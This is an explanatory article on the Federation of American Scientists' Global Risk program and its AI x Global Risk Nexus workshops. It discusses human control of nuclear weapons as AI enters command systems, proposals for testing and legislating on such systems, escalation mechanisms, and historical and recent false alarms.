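# The Federation of American Scientists' Global Risk Program and Its Approach to Emerging Technology

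## The program, its leaders and how it works

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is an independent, nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C. Manhattan Project scientists, who had built the first atomic bombs, founded it in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It took its present name in 1946, when it widened its purpose to preventing global catastrophes. In *Converging Risks* (2026), FAS restates its founding belief that technically trained people have an ethical obligation to see that their work benefits humankind. FAS now also works on climate policy, federal data and government capacity.

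Of the Federation of American Scientists' programs, Global Risk stays closest to the organization's original concern. The Federation describes the program's subject as events that "could permanently cripple or destroy humanity", and gives as examples nuclear war, the next pandemic, a biological attack and a collision with a large near-earth object. Artificial intelligence is not among the examples, and the program has studied it mostly for how it may affect the older dangers, especially nuclear war.

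The program took its present form in October 2023, when FAS put its work on nuclear policy and other emerging threats, along with its long-running Nuclear Information Project, under a new director, Jon B. Wolfsthal. From early 2025 to May 2026 it held a series of expert meetings and published reports on AI with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology.

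### Counting other people's weapons

The Nuclear Information Project publishes estimates of the arsenals of the world's nuclear-armed countries and tracks how they change. Hans Kristensen directs it. He is also an associate senior fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Hans Kristensen*. The project's analysts, who have no inspection rights, work from open sources, including satellite images and photographs. They also teach these methods, and in 2025 FAS started a bootcamp for open-source nuclear analysts with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

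This work is meant to contribute to nuclear risk reduction, which covers measures that make nuclear use less likely, from arms limits to hotlines, whether or not arsenals shrink. A government that does not know what weapons its rival has tends to plan for the worst, and the rival then reacts to those plans. A public estimate, published with its reasoning, gives legislators, journalists and smaller governments a figure that no single intelligence service controls, and anyone can use it to check an official's alarming claim.

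That service has mattered more since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries hold nearly 90% of the world's warheads, and the treaty's verifiable limits had made each side's forces more predictable to the other, according to the advocacy group Foreign Policy for America's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026). No enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals remain, for the first time since the 1970s, according to Kroenig and Marine's *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026).

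Outside estimates cannot replace a treaty, though. In November 2026 the project's analysts used new satellite images to confirm that a security perimeter was still under construction at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, but the images do not show whether American nuclear weapons have already arrived, and the analysts left that question open. Even a good estimate doesn't always reassure people. Kroenig and Marine cite a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035 to argue for a three-way treaty, but someone else could use the same number to argue for a larger American arsenal.

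### Wolfsthal, Lim and the people around them

Before joining FAS, Wolfsthal worked mostly on arms control, inside and outside government. The FAS announcement of his appointment, *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*, describes his earlier work. As a civil servant at the Department of Energy, he spent part of 1995 and 1996 as the on-site monitor at Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear complex. He advised Vice President Biden on nuclear security and nonproliferation from 2009 to 2012, and later became senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. He helped negotiate New START and secure its ratification, and he worked on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration's statement of the purpose of its nuclear weapons. He also helped guide US targeting policy.

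When FAS hired Wolfsthal, its chief executive, Daniel Correa, said he wanted him to expand the Nuclear Information Project's work and expected his record on global threats to help FAS with newer policy problems. Wolfsthal's own writing had been about older problems. He wrote *Deadly Arsenals*, a survey of weapons of mass destruction and their spread, with Joseph Cirincione, and is also the author of *Trillion Dollar Nuclear Triad*.

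His public remarks on AI were cautious and mostly about process. "No one fully understands what AI will do for us or to us," he said in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), adding that good policy starts with having every perspective in the room. He was interested in both the technology and how people behave around it. A year later he made a more pointed complaint, telling the journalist Michael Hirsh that "as far as we can tell" the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how AI should enter nuclear command systems (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

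FAS still listed Wolfsthal as director and leader of the AI project in a January 2026 report, but its March 2026 report calls him the former director. The capstone report of May 2026 thanks him as former director and names no successor.

By then Yong-Bee Lim, a biosecurity specialist, was leading the program's largest AI project, which he saw through to its capstone, *Converging Risks*. He had joined Global Risk, whose core work is nuclear, as associate director in March 2025, with a brief that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) described as covering nuclear weapons, AI and national security, space and other emerging technologies. He wrote his doctorate in biodefense at George Mason University on the safety and culture of do-it-yourself biology, in which amateurs run experiments outside institutions. He has worked at the US departments of defense, energy and health, and before FAS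 he was deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab at the Council on Strategic Risks, another Washington think tank.

Andrew Reddie and Oliver Stephenson also shaped the work. Reddie, who founded and directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, was senior adviser on the capstone and other parts of the project. Stephenson is associate director of FAS's AI and emerging technology policy team, which is separate from Global Risk. Broadly, Global Risk ran the project and supplied the security questions, while Stephenson's team supplied knowledge of the AI systems. For example, Stephenson wrote two of the three background papers for the meeting on cybersecurity. Staff of the Nuclear Information Project helped with the nuclear meeting of February 2026.

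### The AI x Global Risk Nexus project

FAS announced the project in September 2024 as an 18-month effort with a $1.5 million grant. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025), lists the same sum and the same purpose of bringing security and technology experts together on nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security. In FAS's view, experts were discussing these risks separately. Nuclear specialists were focused on command systems, biologists on weapons design and dangerous information, and AI researchers on how fast capabilities would grow. Officials had to deal with all of these issues without a common vocabulary.

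On 27 February 2025, thirty people from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy attended the first meeting, a day-long discussion of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. They also discussed strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Both terms recur throughout the series because FAS's main nuclear worry is that AI in NC3 could damage strategic stability.

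About fifty experts met on cybersecurity in July 2025, and more than sixty came in February 2026 to compare AI with the nuclear age. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) page lists six reports from the workshops:

| Subject | Date of report |
|---|---|
| Nuclear command, control and communications | June 2025 |
| Military integration | December 2025 |
| Biological risks | January 2026 |
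| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | January 2026 |
| Nuclear risks | March 2026 |

AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Two of the six reports are about nuclear weapons, which is a fair indication of the program's priorities.

The project ended on 20 May 2026, twenty months after the announcement. That afternoon, FAS held a forum on Capitol Hill under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) lists two Republican members of the House, Don Bacon and Rich McCormick, among the speakers. That evening, FAS held a gala at the International Spy Museum, where it presented awards and the capstone report, which synthesizes the whole series and sorts AI's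 dangers by threat, vulnerability and consequence. By FAS's count, more than 300 people had attended the workshops, and the project had given six briefings to policymakers and their offices.

### What a roundtable summary is worth

Almost everything the program has published on AI is based on these meetings, which all followed much the same procedure. FAS and the Future of Life Institute invited the guests. A few authors wrote background papers, which the guests read in advance. After the panels, FAS staff wrote up the discussion as a set of findings, mostly without saying who held which view. They then drew up policy options from the discussion and their own later analysis.

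The result is a collection of informed judgments rather than experimental findings. The summaries include no votes or probability estimates. They use phrases such as "participants agreed" and "some attendees noted", but a reader cannot tell whether "some" means three people or thirty. FAS acknowledges part of this in the capstone, where it states that consensus was not the aim.

Such a record shows what well-placed people worry about and where they see gaps in policy, but it is much weaker as proof that a gap exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) states flatly at one point that no government guidance exists for putting AI into NC3. Elsewhere it says, more carefully, that there is no *known* agreed guidance and that the attendees knew of no process for judging proposals. The meeting can support only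 the more careful claim, because thirty people at an unclassified workshop, even with officials among them, cannot rule out the existence of classified guidance.

Another weakness is the delay between a meeting and its report. The cybersecurity meeting took place in July 2025, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* came out in January 2026. It reports that participants put the best AI agents at about 50% reliability on software tasks of roughly an hour, and adds that this had kept improving rapidly since the meeting. Judgments about institutions, such as who is liable for a security failure, go out of date more slowly than judgments about what AI can do.

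Of the 300 or more participants, 64 agreed to let FAS print their names in the capstone. Seven of them work at RAND, a research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, and the others' employers include the Carnegie Endowment and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. FAS reports that frontier AI companies took part, but nobody on the list works for a company that trains the leading models. The closest to one is Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and received one of the awards at the gala. The developers may well have spoken freely because they were anonymous, but outsiders cannot judge how much their knowledge corrected the other participants.

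The grant came from the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. When the grant was announced, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, spoke of AI's power growing "unchecked". Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, wrote the third background paper for the cybersecurity meeting. FAS states in the reports that the views are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect those of funders or participants. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), among others, adds that the policy options do not imply any participant's endorsement.

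These disclaimers make the FAS authors responsible for the text and mean that nobody should cite a recommendation as the view of sixty experts. They don't show how far the funder influenced the choice of questions and guests. There is some evidence that the conclusions were not decided in advance. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the background papers for the February 2026 meeting, and the capstone includes the view that AI is overhyped, which the Future of Life Institute does not share.

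### Since the project ended

The program has largely returned to its older subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive* lists nine Global Risk items between late June and early November 2026, none of which is a new research report on AI and nuclear command. They include an issue brief on the weaknesses of American biosecurity, an argument for banning anti-satellite tests that leave debris in orbit, and a comparison of the new Sentinel missile with the Minuteman III.

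AI has instead been a problem for the tools the program's analysts use. In July the program criticised a Google feature for making fake satellite imagery, which makes it harder for analysts to count missiles from satellite images. In May, a week before the capstone, FAS had also published a long report on using such images to track the growth of AI data centers.

The only direct retrospective on the project is *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, a short blog post for Federation of American Scientists readers from August 2026. Its author, who started out in nuclear nonproliferation, wrote that the project had shifted their attention from nuclear weapons alone to the connections between risks, with AI as a "force multiplier" across them.

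## Human control of nuclear weapons when AI enters command systems

An American president must always be able to use nuclear weapons, even after an attack has wrecked much of the command system, and nobody must ever be able to use them without the president's order. Specialists call this the "always/never" requirement. Its two halves conflict. Locks and codes that stop an unauthorized launch can also delay an authorized one. Letting officers launch on their own if an attack destroys Washington makes retaliation more certain but weakens the president's control.

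Wolfsthal and Stephenson started from this requirement in a background paper for the February 2025 workshop, which the Federation of American Scientists published with its summary of the meeting. The US command system has more than 200 separate programs, and the paper sorts their work into five functions:

- **Situation monitoring:** collecting intelligence, detecting an attack, warning leaders and keeping track of US forces.
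- **Planning:** preparing war plans in advance, so that leaders need less time in a crisis, and adapting them as events change.
- **Decision-making:** assessing the situation, consulting and considering whether to use nuclear weapons.
- **Force management:** assigning, maintaining, training and supporting the weapons and their crews.
- **Force direction:** sending orders to strike, or to stop, and making sure they arrive intact.

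Before a president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, people and software have already picked out the signals that seem to matter and drawn up the options. Most of the debate about AI concerns this earlier work, because hardly anyone in Washington wants a machine to order a nuclear strike.

### The AI that is already there

People in this debate use "AI" for three kinds of software. Rule-based software follows if/then instructions written by programmers. Predictive AI learns patterns from data and uses them to classify, forecast or spot anomalies, for example to find a missile launcher in a satellite image. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, also learns from data but produces new text, images or plans. An engineer can usually trace why a rule-based program raised an alarm, but this is much harder with predictive or generative AI. Those systems may also fail when conditions differ from their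 training data or when an attacker has tampered with that data.

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces automation in nuclear warning to the 1950s, when an air defense network called SAGE used large computers to process radar data. The 2025 workshop summary gives a current example, rule-based software that combines data from several command centers for early warning.

Wolfsthal and Stephenson report that the military has also used narrow, predictive AI tools for years to process signals intelligence and early-warning data, both inside and outside NC3. In a 2026 background paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long adds that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for the first sorting of satellite images. Much American nuclear and conventional targeting is based on those images. Wolfsthal and Stephenson could not tell from public reporting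 whether anyone had put generative AI into NC3.

Workshop participants with government experience thought much of the command system was too old to run modern AI. FAS saw this as an opportunity because the system's modernization was at an early stage, and officials could still write limits on AI into the design.

### Which uses worry specialists

The thirty people at the February 2025 workshop agreed most easily about maintenance and logistics. An AI model that predicts when a part will fail can learn from real failure records. A technician can inspect the part before anyone acts, and a wrong prediction usually wastes some money.

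Participants were more concerned about AI used for planning, targeting and decision support. Decision support systems analyze a situation or propose options to a human who decides. Predicting how a rival leader will act in a nuclear crisis was among the uses that worried participants most. No two nuclear-armed states have ever had a nuclear exchange, so a model has no examples to learn from. Nobody can check the prediction until the leader acts, and there may be only minutes to decide. Participants were less worried about AI when it had a clear measure of success, real data and a human with time to check the output.

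These criteria should stay relevant longer than the workshop's view of the technology. Wolfsthal described AI agents in 2025 as rudimentary. They no longer are, but even a much better model has no record of real nuclear wars to train on. Developers could have a language model invent crises and then train it on them. Anthony Aguirre, who wrote another of the workshop's background papers, saw that as a risk in itself because the model would be learning from its own guesses.

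Other specialists have drawn up rankings too. Long wrote his for the February 2026 roundtable. Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser, wrote his for FAS with funding from the Carnegie Corporation rather than the Future of Life Institute. He cites the 2025 workshop's report, so his ranking is not a fully independent check on it.

| Use of AI | Workshop, 2025 | Long, 2026 | Hays, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
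| Maintenance and logistics | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Early warning | Low risk with rule-based software | Modest added risk | Low for routine sensor checks; high if opaque models drive a launch decision |
| Planning and targeting | High risk | Mostly less risky | Medium risk for targeting |
| Advice on nuclear use | High risk | Riskier as the advice becomes more active | High risk if leaders under time pressure treat it as authoritative |

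The sharpest disagreement is over planning, and it arises partly because the word covers different tasks. Long has in mind sorting images and plotting bomber routes, which already rely on software, and thinks AI might prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The workshop focused more on the menu of options that a president would see. Long is wary of that too, because rapidly generated options could cause trouble for whoever has to choose among them. He considers AI that redesigns an attack in real time among the riskier uses, even if it needs presidential authorization to act. A single risk rating for "planning" therefore makes little sense.

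According to the Federation of American Scientists, the more than sixty people at the 2026 roundtable kept the original five functions and added three: research and development, communications, and diagnostics and maintenance. They saw research as one of the less risky areas and decision support as potentially an extreme risk.

FAS drew several guardrails from that discussion. AI should have no authority to launch, and decision-support tools should have narrow roles, with records that show who was accountable for what. Testing should cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and the performance of the whole human-AI team. An accurate model can still make decisions worse if a tired operator accepts its few mistakes or ignores its correct warnings, and testing the model alone would miss both problems.

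FAS also wants "firebreaks" against function creep. A tool that analysts use to sort satellite images might later start flagging possible launch preparations, and later still send those flags straight to a commander. None of these changes would look like a decision to let AI advise on nuclear war. Under the FAS proposal, each move toward a more sensitive function would need a new review, new tests and new authorization.

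### A president with sole authority and a machine-made briefing

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia has not endorsed such a statement, though Wolfsthal saw signs that its officials think similarly. The phrase "meaningful human control" is supposed to add that people must decide, not merely approve, but the governments have not agreed on what this requires. The 2025 workshop did not settle the question either, and left experts to define the term for Congress.

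The use of AI in a crisis could test human control of nuclear weapons, even though only the president can order a launch. Suppose satellite data indicate missile launches. One AI model selects the signals for the president's briefing, another estimates the enemy's intentions, and a third ranks four possible responses. With a few minutes left to decide, the president picks the top-ranked option.

The case satisfies the simplest reading of the governments' statements because a human has made the decision. But it is about as bad as a use of AI can be by the workshop's criteria, because there is hardly any time, the models have no real wars to learn from, and the president cannot check the output.

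Aguirre's paper, also in the Federation of American Scientists report, explains why formal authority may give humans little real control over these systems. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the workshop. He is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. People rely on technology more under heavy time pressure, and a warning of an enemy launch leaves almost no time to verify anything. Staff who have never learned the limits of AI may also misread its output and pass the mistake up the chain of command. Humans would then be part of a decision process they no longer control or fully understand.

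Aguirre's main historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when the early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. His decision shows that a person can overrule a machine, but Aguirre argues that few would. One case is not enough to establish how few, and he offers no experiments with nuclear crews or national leaders. The tendency to defer to machines is plausible here and well known in other fields, but nobody has publicly measured its strength in nuclear command.

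People can also trust machines too little. Hays mentions the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning about rushed decisions. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. If the crew had trusted the computer more, the 290 people killed might have lived. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that people can ignore useful analysis as well as over-rely on it. Some workshop participants thought AI might correct human biases.

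A defender of the AI briefing could also reply that no president has ever seen unfiltered information, because officers already filter it. Long points out that American presidents have long had a binder of reference material, the "Black Book", to help them decide quickly. He asks what would change if the same pages were on a tablet, then if the tablet linked to databases, then if it guessed what the president wanted to know, and finally if it recommended a course of action. Each step is small and might be reasonable. Long thinks each probably adds risk, but he does not claim to know which step goes too far.

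Wolfsthal answers that human advisers, unlike the tablet, are part of the system of checks and balances, because Congress often confirms or promotes the senior officials who advise a president. A president can also ask a general for reasons and hear another official disagree. Software can steer a choice in less obvious ways. Wolfsthal compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected," though both might describe the same event.

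The most useful test of control is probably whether the president could discover that the advice was wrong in time to reject it. That would require a source of information that does not pass through the same models, advisers who have seen the options the software discarded, and enough time to question them. A briefing by humans could also fail this test if the warning left only five minutes. The problem of nominal control therefore predates AI, though AI could make it worse and harder to notice. Whether AI would give leaders more or less time is a separate dispute.

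### The case for a "dead hand"

Some analysts want more automation, including in the decision to launch. Wolfsthal and Stephenson cite *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*, a 2024 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. A dead hand is a system that can retaliate after an attack has killed or cut off the country's leaders. Lowther and McGiffin are concerned with the "always" half of the requirement. They argue that an enemy might be tempted to attack if it believed fast or stealthy missiles could destroy Washington before a president gave an order, and that an automatic response would remove the temptation.

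It is a serious argument, and the Soviet Union acted on it by building Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. In the Federation of American Scientists report on the 2026 roundtable, Long attributes this to Soviet politics, in which there was no clear line of succession and civilian leaders did not trust the military, so they were reluctant to hand authority to a successor or a commander. The United States has used both alternatives at various times, through a legal line of succession and by delegating some authority to officers.

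Those methods also carry risks, since an officer with delegated authority could misjudge an attack. But they leave a person able to doubt the warning, as Petrov did. Hays would instead address the underlying fear by making communications and forces tough enough to survive a first strike. An enemy who expects American submarines and airborne command posts to survive has little to gain from killing the president quickly. The case for a dead hand is strongest for a government that trusts neither its successors nor its generals, so such a government might be the next to build one.

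### What Strategic Command wants

US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has asked for much less than this. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to Hays. AI would stay subordinate to human authority, and a human would remain "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

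The command's reasons go beyond speed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, Cotton said in 2024 that AI could help combine nuclear and conventional operations and share data with allies faster. He also wanted research into AI's possible unintended effects on nuclear decisions. Hays sees a further benefit in communications, where AI could detect jamming during an attack and reroute messages faster than human operators could. That would strengthen the "always" half without affecting the decision to launch.

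The Biden administration had already made Cotton's promise, in almost the same words, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The promise covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision, but it doesn't rule out the AI-ranked briefing, because an officer who forwards a model's ranking with no means of checking it is still technically in the loop. In its 2025 report, FAS responded that before installing AI, the government should find out whether a change in doctrine, a reorganization or simpler equipment would bring the same benefit at lower risk. Strategic Command may have made such comparisons in secret.

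### Two proposals for checking the systems

Hays and the risk framework memo, written by a fellow in an FAS program for new policy writers, agree that a human "in the loop" is not enough. They differ on who should decide whether a system is safe.

The memo would assign this work to existing offices. Strategic Command, the agency that looks after the warheads, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write a common framework, which Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false information, using data similar to what it would handle in service, because a good score on public tests may not predict performance on secret military data. They would watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack both the software and its users, for example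 with poisoned training data.

Hays wants a new National NC3 AI Certification Authority, with experts from inside and outside government. It would set minimum standards, oversee independent tests and require a system to requalify whenever the model or its surroundings changed materially. A separate authority would find it easier to reject a system than the command in the memo's plan, which would help write and run the tests for technology it wants. Creating the authority would take legislation and years of work, but it could start by using the memo's tests.

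Hays also makes a technical proposal, which is to give the command system three fully independent AI systems, one for daily use and two in isolation, and have officials compare their advice during an alert. Disagreement would show leaders that the evidence was ambiguous and leave room for political judgment. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because three models trained on the same thin record of nuclear crises could easily make the same mistake, and a president who saw all three agree would be even less likely to doubt them.

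### What American law requires

Congress first addressed the subject directly in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The section states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision. It contains no ban or penalty. It also concerns how a decision is carried out, so a president who used an AI-ranked briefing to reach that decision would comply.

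The next year's National Defense Authorization Act became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* The Institute for Law & AI considers five of its provisions especially important for AI, including a steering committee on the future of AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five is specifically about nuclear command.

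In March 2026 U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a firmer rule. Her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, finished on 10 June, would then prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The provision mostly follows a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is broader than Slotkin's wording because it covers the decision to launch or detonate as well as the execution, and it would rule out an AI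 dead hand. The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

Even the committee's ban would probably allow a machine to filter the evidence and rank the options, as long as the president made the choice. Other parts of the draft come closer to the FAS guardrails. They would create a record of failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

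By 15 October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate version had cleared only committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI.

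## Military AI and strategic stability

Armed forces use AI mostly for work unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as sorting intelligence, choosing targets and planning supplies. FAS worries that a mistake in one of these uses could convince a nuclear-armed rival that a much bigger attack is coming. A government could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it keeps AI out of its nuclear command system.

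The Federation of American Scientists devoted a December 2025 report to military integration of AI and returned to the subject in its May 2026 capstone, which uses the armed forces as a main example of a high-risk setting for AI. In the capstone, the Federation argues that military AI will often fail for mundane reasons. The data come from commercial satellites, contractors and allies, so tracing an error to its source can be very hard. The armed services test systems to different standards, and officials often measure success by how many systems they have fielded, which rewards haste. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy that treats adoption as a race.

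Nuclear planning lacks real cases to learn from, and conventional war has the same problem because its use of AI is recent and uneven. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulations, which may not capture how an enemy adapts. The capstone's warning about simulations is more credible because one of its authors designs wargames and, according to a footnote, would benefit if developers used simulated data to validate their models.

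### How a mistake could escalate

The capstone describes four mechanisms that could turn a local error into a nuclear crisis: misinterpretation, decision compression, escalation across domains, and irreversibility. All four work through people's perceptions and decisions, and none requires a machine that acts on its own. FAS cites Michael Horowitz's 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* to support that emphasis.

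A hypothetical case shows how the four are connected. Two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are fighting a conventional war. An AI model that helps A choose targets recommends striking a radar that directs B's air defenses. An officer approves the strike, and a missile destroys the radar. Neither the officer nor the people who built the model's database knew that B also used the radar to watch for nuclear missiles. Specialists call this sharing of systems between conventional and nuclear forces "entanglement."

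**Misinterpretation.** B now has to work out what A intended. A only wanted to protect its aircraft, but a country planning a nuclear attack would also start by blinding its enemy's warning system. B's own AI model combines the loss of the radar with other intelligence and produces a higher estimate of the likelihood of a nuclear attack. B's analysts can't easily trace why the estimate rose, and those who already expected the worst from A take it as confirmation.

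**Decision compression** means that leaders have less time to check, consult and decide. FAS considers it the most structurally significant of the four. B's leaders fear that they will soon lose more radars, so they consult fewer people and leave some choices to commanders in the field. Some officers trust the model too much, and others ignore it because it has been wrong before. Waiting for better evidence might look weak. B moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases.

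**Escalation across domains.** The conventional strike has already affected B's nuclear forces. FAS describes two other ways a conflict can escalate, through cyberattacks that lead to physical force and through false information. If B's military network failed that evening for an unrelated reason, B's officials would probably suspect A. A fake video of A's bombers taking off would be easy to believe.

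A cannot reverse its mistake, because it cannot give B its radar back. It could admit the error, but its leaders may not want to look weak, and B might not believe them. When A sees B's missiles moving, it puts its own nuclear forces on alert, which B takes as proof that it was right. Each side is now responding to what the other has actually done, so discovering the original error would no longer end the crisis.

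Most of this could happen without AI. In a 1991 book that FAS cites, the political scientist Barry Posen wrote about conventional wars that escalate by accident, and a human planner with an old map could have picked the same radar. AI would matter if it produced so many targets that officers stopped examining each one, or if it made errors harder to trace. It might also prevent the strike by checking every proposed target against a list of known warning sites. The capstone gives no probabilities and does not treat instability as inevitable. The four mechanisms are a good guide to what a government should check, but they cannot show that military AI has made war more likely overall.

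### Two false alarms

FAS uses the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught as its historical example of misinterpretation. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors of Oko, a new satellite warning system. Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real attack, and because he did not fully trust the system.

Petrov could overrule the Oko warning system because his reasons for doubt did not come from it. The case cannot show whether AI would make false alarms more or less common, because Oko did not use machine learning. In his background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of today's semi-automated warning. An AI system could compare sensor readings with records of earlier launches and add intelligence about how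 ready the enemy's forces are.

Records of earlier observations might well have helped Oko recognize the reflections, but the added intelligence could have made things worse. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and relations with Washington were terrible. A model that took the political situation into account might have rated an American attack as more likely when Petrov needed a reason to doubt it.

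A more recent case did involve AI. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, people across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false, but that the military had already begun planning a response. Biddle (2026) adds in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

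Biddle's title claims more than the evidence supports, since nobody knows how China would have responded to an interception. But the incident shows the capstone's first mechanism in an actual military operation, with a human analyst supervising the model. Petrov was looking at a warning screen and knew that the system was new, whereas officers who receive a finished intelligence report may not even know that a language model helped write it.

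### Would AI give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning often argue that it would calm a crisis by giving leaders longer to decide. Participants discussed this as a key objective at the February 2025 workshop, and some of them agreed that a longer window would be beneficial. The argument has five premises:

1. A leader who receives warning of a nuclear attack has too little time to check it and consult advisers.
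2. AI can detect and assess a possible attack faster than existing systems.
3. Leaders would use the minutes saved to check and consult.
4. Rivals would not react in ways that take those minutes away again.
5. Leaders with more time are less likely to order a nuclear strike by mistake.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the fifth is plausible. The second is probably true, but the gain could be small. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could still improve how these systems process, verify and present information. But it cannot change a missile's flight time, so it can only save the time that people and older software now spend on analysis. That might be very little, because so much of the work is already automated.

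The third premise is weaker. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the 2025 workshop worried that AI could shorten the time for decisions even when its designers wanted to lengthen it. If an assessment arrives in one minute rather than six, the president could spend the five minutes saved asking questions, but could also take the speed as a sign that an answer is due. A military that gets used to fast analysis may also start planning around fast decisions.

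The fourth premise depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose A's new software lets it respond to an attack several minutes sooner. A may regard those minutes as time to think, but B sees an enemy that can act faster, which gives B a reason to speed up its own systems. Both sides could end up with less time to think than before, even though their software has improved.

A panelist at the February 2026 roundtable also argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because talking to a rival through diplomats and other human channels is slow and leaves room for restraint. This is compatible with giving leaders more time, but it matters where the time comes from. Cutting the minutes a computer spends matching radar tracks would do no harm. But if the time is saved by skipping a call between two generals who know each other, the leader loses a conversation that might have ended the alarm.

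FAS's most practical objection is that there are other ways to gain time, which is why it wants AI compared with non-AI alternatives. The clearest example would be a change in doctrine that ends plans to launch missiles before enemy warheads land. A president who did not have to fire within minutes could wait to see whether the attack was real, gaining far more time than any software could save. Critics say this change would risk losing the missiles in fixed silos. It is safe only if enough other weapons would survive the attack.

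The time argument therefore does not work as a general case for AI in nuclear warning, because its weakest premises are about how leaders and rival governments behave, which better software cannot guarantee. It may still work for a particular tool, such as a system that gives earlier warning and shows the president the underlying evidence without recommending a response, if that system also does better than the alternatives.

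### Hidden forces and China

Second-strike forces are weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. They are mostly submarines and mobile missiles, which survive because the enemy doesn't know where they are. AI could make them easier to find by searching huge amounts of satellite imagery and other sensor data for faint traces. The Federation of American Scientists warns in its report on the 2026 roundtable that this may weaken some countries' ability to retaliate. A government that expects to lose its hidden weapons has a reason to use them early.

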